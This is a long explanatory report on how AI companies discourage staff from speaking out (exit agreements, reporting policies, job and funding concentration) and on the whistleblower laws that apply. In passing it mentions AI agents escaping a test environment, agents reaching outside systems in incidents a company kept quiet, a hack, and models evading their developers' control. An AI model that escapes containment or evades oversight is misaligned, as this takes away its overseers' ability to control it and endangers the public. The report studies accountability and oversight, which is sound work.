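The terms became public because reporters wanted to know why former staff were so quiet. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of the Superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned." On 17 May Piper published her account of the exit agreement in Vox. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

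Vox's second report, five days after the first, made that last claim harder to accept. Altman had signed the April 2023 contract that contained the 60-day rule, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter. In a leaked message, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman could have signed a long contract without reading every clause. Kwon's message is stronger evidence against the company, because it means some staff knew of the problem for weeks before OpenAI acted.

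As long as former employees believed that OpenAI could cancel their vested units, it did not need to cancel any to keep them quiet, and it may well never have done so.

After Altman's apology, OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and told former employees in writing that it would not enforce the ones they had signed, except in mutual agreements, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (CNBC, 2024). It did not say how many people had signed mutual agreements.

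OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 it repeated that they bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason. When Vox published its second report, the company had also not promised to stop using its control over share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price as others and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

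### Terms at other companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. But he said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and he said the company regretted this.

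Little is publicly known about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their terms could still be as harsh as OpenAI's, which a secrecy clause helped to hide for years. However, OpenAI may have been unusual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first report, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The other six signed anonymously,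 and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Because whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, the signatories asked the companies themselves to accept four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
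2. It should set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should let staff raise concerns with all of these, and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

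OpenAI had already met much of the first demand when it changed its exit papers. The fourth is the most contentious, because it would sometimes allow staff to publish confidential material. Critics say such a right would put valuable secrets at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have made a similar argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, The Information reported in 2026. Anthropic did endorse one such law, California's SB 53, in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

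The signatories had anticipated the objection. They agreed that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. Until one did, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders also distinguished trade secrets from confidential information. He used "trade secrets" for information about how a system works that a rival could use to copy it. Confidential information is a much larger category, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. On this view, an engineer could reveal that executives had ignored a failed safety test without helping anyone build the model.

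The distinction answers much of the objection, but some cases fit both categories. A full explanation of why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, for example, might reveal the technique behind it, and a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment could help someone else arrange another escape. Such information is better given to a regulator or an outside evaluator than to the public, which is a good argument for the second principle.

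The fourth principle also does not specify who decides whether other processes have failed. If managers carefully considered a researcher's warning and rejected it, she might sincerely believe that the process had failed, while they would say that it had worked.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke securities law by making employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The SEC pays awards to some people whose information leads to a successful case, and it has a rule against impeding people who want to report to it.

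The 2024 release gives the allegation some support. An employee who signed it could take part in an agency's investigation, but waived "any monetary or other recovery" if the agency pursued a claim on her behalf. Another clause waived further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. OpenAI could argue that neither clause covers an SEC award, since the company would not pay it. But an employee reading the release without a lawyer, with a week to sign, could easily have concluded that she would get nothing for reporting. The release also required her to notify OpenAI's personnel department promptly if a court or agency ordered her to disclose something.

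Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman in 2024 about the allegedly illegal terms in OpenAI's agreements. His office has since cited restrictive agreements at AI companies as a reason for a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

Companies can also influence what staff say by setting up internal channels for their concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns. The policy routed reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI in any resulting dispute, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out.

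The version of the policy that OpenAI adopted in January 2026 gives the main role to its Compliance team. Staff can report to Compliance directly or through an "Integrity Line", which lets the team reply to anonymous reporters without learning who they are. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The policy goes further than most statutes because it protects reports of dangers that break no law. Staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first.

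OpenAI treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, the company investigates whether it happened. If she reports that a model is dangerous, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

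Suppose the hypothetical researcher with three weeks until a launch worked at OpenAI. Compliance could find that the executive who overruled her had made an informed decision and close the matter, or it could send her memo to the board's committee, which might delay the launch. The policy sets no deadline for this review. OpenAI normally promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days, but that deadline would fall after the launch.

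She could write to California's attorney general, whose hotline the policy mentions. She would have less protection if she told METR or a reporter, because the outside authorities OpenAI lists are all public bodies. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper access to systems and using unapproved communication channels. These resemble the accusations Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they faced.

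OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is also limited, because its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management." A manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably call the punishment performance management. Still, any employer needs some such exception, because without one a poor worker could avoid dismissal by filing a report.

It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise in court. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, says in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that company policies generally create no legal rights unless they expressly say so, and that at-will contracts usually preserve management's freedom to dismiss employees. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of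 AIWI's 13 recommendations, but people who raised concerns could not appeal the result.

### The other companies' policies

Anthropic has published its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on testing and safeguards. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff can make them anonymously through an outside provider's software. According to AIWI, some outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel. Anthropic has not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct.

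Anthropic's narrow policy could suit the invented researcher better than OpenAI's broad one. She believes her company has departed from its own safety policy, and Anthropic offers its anonymous channel specifically for reporting possible breaches of its policy. A colleague who thought the safety policy itself was too weak would have nothing to report through that channel, but could suggest improvements in the general forum that Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes.

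AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. Google's general code of conduct is public, names places to report and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In a survey for the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI confirmed that it had a policy but kept it private. Outsiders therefore cannot check who at Meta or xAI would receive a report about a dangerous model, or how far any of the three companies' promises cover such a report. All large developers in California must now offer some staff an anonymous internal channel, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, but an employee may still not know who reads her report.

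### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative began a campaign for frontier AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 30 backers, including Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Its founder, Karl Koch, argued that publication helps insiders see how they are protected and lets outsiders point out gaps. Someone choosing between two job offers could also compare the companies' rules. One company, which the initiative has not named, responded with a letter demanding that it stop, according to The Information.

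The campaign's influence is hard to measure. OpenAI published its first policy nine months before the campaign started, after the dispute over its exit papers. It told AIWI it was already revising that policy when it received the group's criticisms. Anthropic published its partial policy after the campaign began, but California's new law was also approaching.

AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally, even at companies with good policies. It cites research by Kohn and others, which found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The advice is sensible, but the figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than reporting externally. Most employees report internally first, so they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if both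 routes were equally risky.

To judge the risk of using her company's reporting channel, an employee would need to know how many people had used it, how often a report changed a decision, and how many of the people who made reports still worked there a year later. AIWI's campaign also asks companies to publish evidence of how well their reporting systems work. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six companies and found that none had done so.

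## How does a small number of employers and funders raise the cost of criticism?

A researcher who has never signed a non-disparagement agreement may still have good reasons to keep quiet. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so if she criticises her employer, she has few other places to do similar work. Most of her wealth may also be tied up in the company, and it may sponsor her visa. People outside these companies are freer to speak, but many rely on them for money, computing power or access.

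### Few places to do the work

In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven and xAI five, a total of 43, while the United States as a whole produced 50. For an American researcher who falls out with one of these four companies, the obvious places to apply are the other three, Meta and some start-ups. These figures are only a rough guide to who is hiring, because the index counts models rather than jobs and Epoch AI picks its list by hand.

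Brookings warned that such concentration could bring the usual problems of monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can set the terms. There is little sign of this in salaries, because AI companies compete hard for staff. But a critic may have fewer job options than an equally skilled colleague if companies are wary of hiring someone who has embarrassed an employer. Outsiders can't measure how wary companies are, because hiring records are private.

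A researcher who leaves frontier work also loses access to the models and information she needs for her research. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as size, about some of their most expensive models. She can properly study how these models behave before launch only with the company's consent, and usually only while working for it. This gives her a reason to stay besides money, and that reason is probably strongest for the people who worry most about safety.

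A researcher who stays at a company may still be unable to publish what she finds. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that a "chilling effect" had developed at OpenAI on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

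Foreign staff who are dismissed can also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. That is a short time for a job search in a field with few employers. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, so fewer newcomers will face this problem. That figure doesn't measure how many current staff depend on a visa, or whether they stay silent because of it.

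Reputation matters more when the people hiring all know one another. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed Barret Zoph, one of its founders, and unnamed sources gave reporters a damaging reason. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hired him at once and told its staff that it did not share the concerns. An unproven accusation can spread through the industry within days, but an employer that wants someone badly enough can disregard it. Zoph, however, was not known as a safety critic. An accusation of mishandling secrets, like the one OpenAI made against Korbak, Balesni and Wang, may be harder to disregard because other employers also have secrets to protect.

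### Pay in shares

Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff. This pay totaled about 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The $1.5 million is a mean, so a few very large grants may have raised it well above what a typical employee received.

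An employee who loses her job normally loses her unvested shares. How much she loses depends on the vesting schedule, and OpenAI's has become more generous. The company cut the wait for the first shares from a year to six months and then abolished it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. OpenAI was trying to stop Meta from hiring away its staff, but the change also helps critics, because a researcher dismissed after five months now keeps some of her shares.

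Vested shares are safer, especially after the company goes public, because former employees can then usually sell them without its permission once any initial waiting period ends.

### An illustrative sum

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine:

*expected loss = chance of dismissal × (lost shares + lost pay)*

The invented researcher whose memo failed to delay a launch is now considering making her concerns public. The figures in this example are assumptions, not estimates for any real company. She earns $400,000 a year in cash and owns $2 million in vested shares. She also has $3 million in unvested shares, about two years' worth at OpenAI's average. Speaking out would raise her chance of being fired by ten percentage points.

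If the company dismisses the researcher, she loses her unvested shares. If it can also block her from selling shares indefinitely, the estimate includes her vested shares in the loss. This is a pessimistic assumption, because she might be able to sell them if the company later goes public. She goes a year without pay unless a rival makes her an offer, in which case she starts work after three months and receives $2 million in new shares to replace some of those she lost.

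| Can she sell her vested shares? | Does a rival hire her? | Loss if dismissed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $5.4 million | $540,000 |
| Yes | No | $3.4 million | $340,000 |
| No | Yes | $3.1 million | $310,000 |
| Yes | Yes | $1.1 million | $110,000 |

Being able to sell her shares and having a rival's job offer together reduce her expected loss by about four-fifths. If the chance of dismissal were two percentage points instead of ten, her expected loss in the worst case would be $108,000, almost the same as in the best case now. A credible promise that the company would not retaliate would therefore help her about as much as a stock-market listing and a job offer combined. Outsiders know less about the chance of dismissal than about any other number in this estimate.

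The expected loss of $540,000 probably understates how frightening the decision is, because she will lose either nothing or $5.4 million. Someone with a mortgage and most of her savings in one company may refuse a gamble that a richer colleague would accept. Even if she keeps her shares, their price may fall if the public believes her.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of speaking. If her warning prevents an accident, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, while she alone bears the losses. A researcher who weighed only her own interests would stay quiet even when the public would gain far more than she would lose.

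### Does scarce talent protect critics?

Some people think AI researchers are unusually safe from retaliation because companies need them too much to punish them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives. Competition for staff in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people.

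California law makes it easier for AI researchers to change employers by voiding most non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor after leaving a job. Senior researchers do move between rivals. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). But the law doesn't oblige a rival to make an offer, and it leaves confidentiality agreements in force.

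At least one prominent critic has found work at a rival. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. But he had not been accused of breaking any rule, and his new employer advertised its concern for safety.

The dismissed researchers have had more mixed results. Gebru, Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and Kim all found or created good positions, but none was at another frontier AI company. They may not have wanted such a job, and four people are too few to establish a pattern. Still, their experience fits the idea that critics can easily find work but may struggle to get another job at a frontier AI company.

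Staff also seem to have changed OpenAI's policy in the autumn of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson said that what the company was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. A growing political backlash against AI also gave executives a reason to change course.

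The July petition on pacing is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies' official accounts endorsed it, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The petition asks the US government to support work on ways of slowing AI development and does not accuse any employer of anything. Signing it carried little risk for a junior researcher whose bosses had also signed.

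Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a better test. He criticised the company's safety practices directly, and several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. They lowered the risk for one another, because a company would lose a lot by dismissing them all. But this protection works only for concerns that many people can discuss. If only three employees have seen a worrying test result, their other colleagues can't vouch for it.

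Rare skills probably give the most protection to people whose work the company needs most, and someone whose job is to find reasons for delay may not be among them. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang together, which suggests that rare skills don't protect everyone who has them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

The scarcity of AI researchers may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems take over much of that work, companies will need individual researchers less, and those researchers will have less power to object.

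### Industry money in universities

Universities ought to be a good source of criticism because tenured professors don't depend on companies like OpenAI for their jobs. But they need money for students and computers, and technology companies provide some of it.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined the websites and CVs of 267 research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to find out who had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had. Of the 33 among them who had written at least one recent paper on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had. When they also counted company money for graduate study and any past work for the companies, including internships, the shares rose to 84% and 97%.

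The funding of 118 professors remained unknown, so the true share with direct company grants could be anywhere between 29% and 73%. An award from early in someone's career counted the same as a current grant. Ethics specialists were no more likely to have received company money than AI professors in general, of whom 48 out of 83 (58%) had, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists.

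Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology industry with tobacco companies, which funded scientists to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They did not claim that technology companies intended to influence research, but argued that funding can influence it anyway, because professors who need grants may drift towards questions that companies like. Their survey measured who received money and did not test whether recipients became less critical.

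In a 2023 *Science* article, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced the growth of industry's advantage in staff and computing. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author grew from 22% to 38%. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

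The flow of graduates into industry may since have reversed. A summary of the AI Index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry. The 70% figure is therefore best treated as historical. More graduates in universities could mean more independent critics, if they can get the computing power they need.

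Newer funding figures are also less dramatic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Large technology companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded far more, about 51% between 2018 and 2022. These are lower bounds, because authors don't always name their funders, and a paper that company employees write on salary may acknowledge no grant.

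Social media research offers better evidence on hidden ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding from, collaboration with or employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have spotted one in only 20%. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

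Many undisclosed ties to industry may be the result of carelessness. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but differ on whether to declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. A company would probably prefer the first topic, since it draws attention to users' behaviour. The study could not show that funding caused the difference, because researchers who already preferred that topic may have been more likely to seek company support. It also covers research on social media rather than AI, though Google, Meta and Microsoft are major funders of both.

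AI companies now supply academics with tools as well as grants. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began a programme to give 10,000 academics free use of its models, according to Campbell's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (2026). Anthropic gives scientists free use of Claude and has recruited foundations and research institutions as partners, according to its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). In October, the two companies joined the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science, in a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

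These programmes have scientific value, and a mathematician who finds an error in a proof has little reason to hide it. The risk is greater for someone who studies the companies' conduct. If her laboratory depends on free credits, a company could punish her by declining to renew them, and it would not have to give a reason.

### Nonprofits and outside evaluators

Many nonprofits that work on AI safety depend on a few wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest funder in the field, and it drew most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A group that gets half its budget from one donor has to consider that donor's opinion before it criticizes a company, even if the donor has never asked it to.

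Funders and companies also share staff. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He showed his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, to both organisations before publishing it, which is ordinary courtesy, and said he was speaking only for himself. But a nonprofit that criticises Anthropic may be criticising its grant officer's former colleague. We can only guess how often this leads anyone to soften a report.

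Evaluators depend on companies more directly, because they need a company's permission to see anything that is not public. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that outsiders check whether companies follow their own safety policies. The invented researcher's memo raised this question, and such a review might give her someone to tell. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but they also warn that staff may censor themselves.

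Under a voluntary scheme of this kind, the company would choose the reviewer, pay the fees and decide what to show. It has a legitimate security reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But the same limits would let a company hide an embarrassing document. Koch and his co-authors argue that a company policing itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

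An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. But METR published a damaging account of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026, and OpenAI still agreed in November to give it access. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then, and a less famous evaluator reporting on a less famous incident might not have received access.

Some outsiders can discover incidents without a company's permission. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident involving its agents, until external investigators found it. Those agents had reached systems outside the company, where other people could see the traces. A test that goes wrong on a company's own isolated computers leaves no traces that outsiders can see.

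## What does the law protect now, and what has Congress proposed?

No federal statute specifically protects staff of private AI companies who report dangers, so American researchers must rely mainly on state law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The federal laws that protect private-sector workers rarely cover warnings about an AI model.

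Employees of government contractors are a partial exception. Federal law protects them when they report wrongdoing, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. This includes reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier AI companies sell to federal agencies, so some of their staff may already have a federal claim if they report such a danger to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. However, a court could decide that the danger must be related to the government contract. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would widen a parallel rule for defence contractors from "an employee" to "a protected individual". The Senate passed the bill in May, but the House must also approve it.

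### Who may report, and what

Five other laws matter most to AI staff. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026 and protects some staff at companies that train the largest models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). New York has a general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The UK relies on its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998.

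SB 53 protects the narrowest group, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The hypothetical researcher, who tests agents, almost certainly qualifies. A contractor does not, and neither does a sales engineer who overhears executives discussing the researcher's memo, though the sales engineer could still use section 1102.5, which covers any employee. New York also covers former employees and independent contractors, and the UK covers agency staff and some contractors. The EU directive is the broadest. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, unpaid trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help them report it.

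Section 1102.5 covers a report only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of a law or regulation. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), both of the legal research group LawAI, described a hypothetical case that this might not cover. A company's test finds that users can trick its new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company misrepresents the test results in public and adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around. They doubted that an employee who reported this to the government would have any legal recourse if the company fired her, because it was far from certain that the company had broken a law.

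SB 53 has since changed the answer in California, but its clause on dangers is narrow. The clause protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The hypothetical company's tens of millions of dollars in damage would fall far short of the threshold. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack would also have had trouble meeting it.

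SB 53's clause on violations is more useful. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how well a company follows its framework. Staff can now report breaches of these rules as violations of state law, and employees outside the safety teams can do so under section 1102.5.

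The hypothetical researcher may therefore be able to name a law that the launch violated, if the safety policy her company departed from is its published framework. Much would depend on the framework's wording. A company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards can argue that monitoring was appropriate. It is also allowed to change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

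New York and the UK protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. New York's statute covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths, and the UK's covers a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The EU directive covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. Ignoring such a risk may well breach the Act, in which case the directive protects people who report it.

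All five laws use some form of reasonable-belief standard.

### Where a report may go

Both California laws protect reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, while SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general and federal authorities. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knew about the violation, which helps a researcher whose managers have seen the same test results.

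Large developers must also give the employees whom SB 53 covers an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whom a report accuses. These rules suit slow problems better than urgent ones. If a launch is three weeks away, the researcher's first update could arrive after the model is on sale.

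In New York, a worker is generally expected to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions for imminent dangers and for cases where the employer might destroy evidence. The EU directive lets workers go straight to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's maker can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can reply through a secure inbox. The directive did not apply to AI Act breaches during the tool's first eight months, so early users took a greater risk.

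European law is also more open to public disclosure. A worker in the EU may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

British law can protect a worker who tells a journalist or an outside group, but only if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. Usually she must also have told her employer or a regulator already, or have good grounds to fear retaliation for doing so. The UK keeps a list of regulators that workers can approach under less strict conditions, but a general warning about a model's abilities may not fall within any regulator's remit.

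### Proving retaliation, and what a worker gets

Both California laws use the contributing-factor test and hold the employer to the same demanding standard of proof that UBS faced. The EU directive favours the worker even more. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes a connection unless the employer proves it had other, justified grounds. New York's statute has no contributing-factor test. In the UK, a worker claiming unfair dismissal wins only if her disclosure was the main reason for it.

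This element could decide a case like those at OpenAI, where the company says staff mishandled information. If an employee broke a rule and her employer also resented her reports to a regulator, a British tribunal would ask which reason mattered more in her dismissal. A California court would require the company to prove that it would have dismissed her for the breach alone.

A worker who wins under section 1102.5 can recover her job, her lost pay and her lawyers' fees, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. SB 53 provides for lawyers' fees and for court orders before trial, such as one returning her to work. When deciding whether to grant such an order, the judge must consider how the company's conduct may discourage other staff from speaking up. New York allows extra damages for wilful retaliation, and British tribunals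 can award compensation without the usual cap. None of the five laws provides for rewards for information.

### Trade secrets

A researcher who takes a test report to an official may worry that the company will sue her for revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 can give her immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret laws. To qualify, she must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

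The immunity is a defence against liability and does not stop the company from dismissing a researcher. It requires a suspected violation of law, so a researcher who reports only a danger can't rely on it. It does not cover evaluators or journalists.

Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could argue that the statute doesn't protect a researcher because it dismissed her for revealing, in a report to an official, how its model works. She would reduce this risk by describing the test result but not the technique behind the model, if that is enough to explain the danger.

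### The researcher's four choices

The table shows what legal protection the invented researcher would have, depending on whom she told. The entries for EU law apply if she works in her company's Paris office. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but she probably couldn't use the directive against an American employer that fired her for it.

| Whom she tells | California law | EU law |
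|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she reasonably believes that the company broke its framework or another law, or that the danger is catastrophic | Protected if she reasonably believes that the company breached the AI Act |
| A public official | Protected on the same terms | Protected on the same terms, with no need to tell her manager first |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Usually not protected |
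| A reporter | Not protected | Protected only if officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent or manifest |

Her memo to the executive protects her less than it appears to. It describes a test result and asks for a delay but doesn't mention a violation. If the company fired her, its lawyers could argue that she had reported a technical finding and expressed a preference about the schedule. Citing the relevant clause of the company's framework would make that argument harder to make.

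A researcher is best protected if she tells a public official, but that might not delay the launch. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law gives him no power to approve models before release. He can still investigate, and at about the time of the October dismissals he subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity risks from its models, Nolan reported. A researcher in Paris who wanted to go to the press before the launch could not wait three months for officials to act, so she would have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. If a court disagreed, she would lose her protection.

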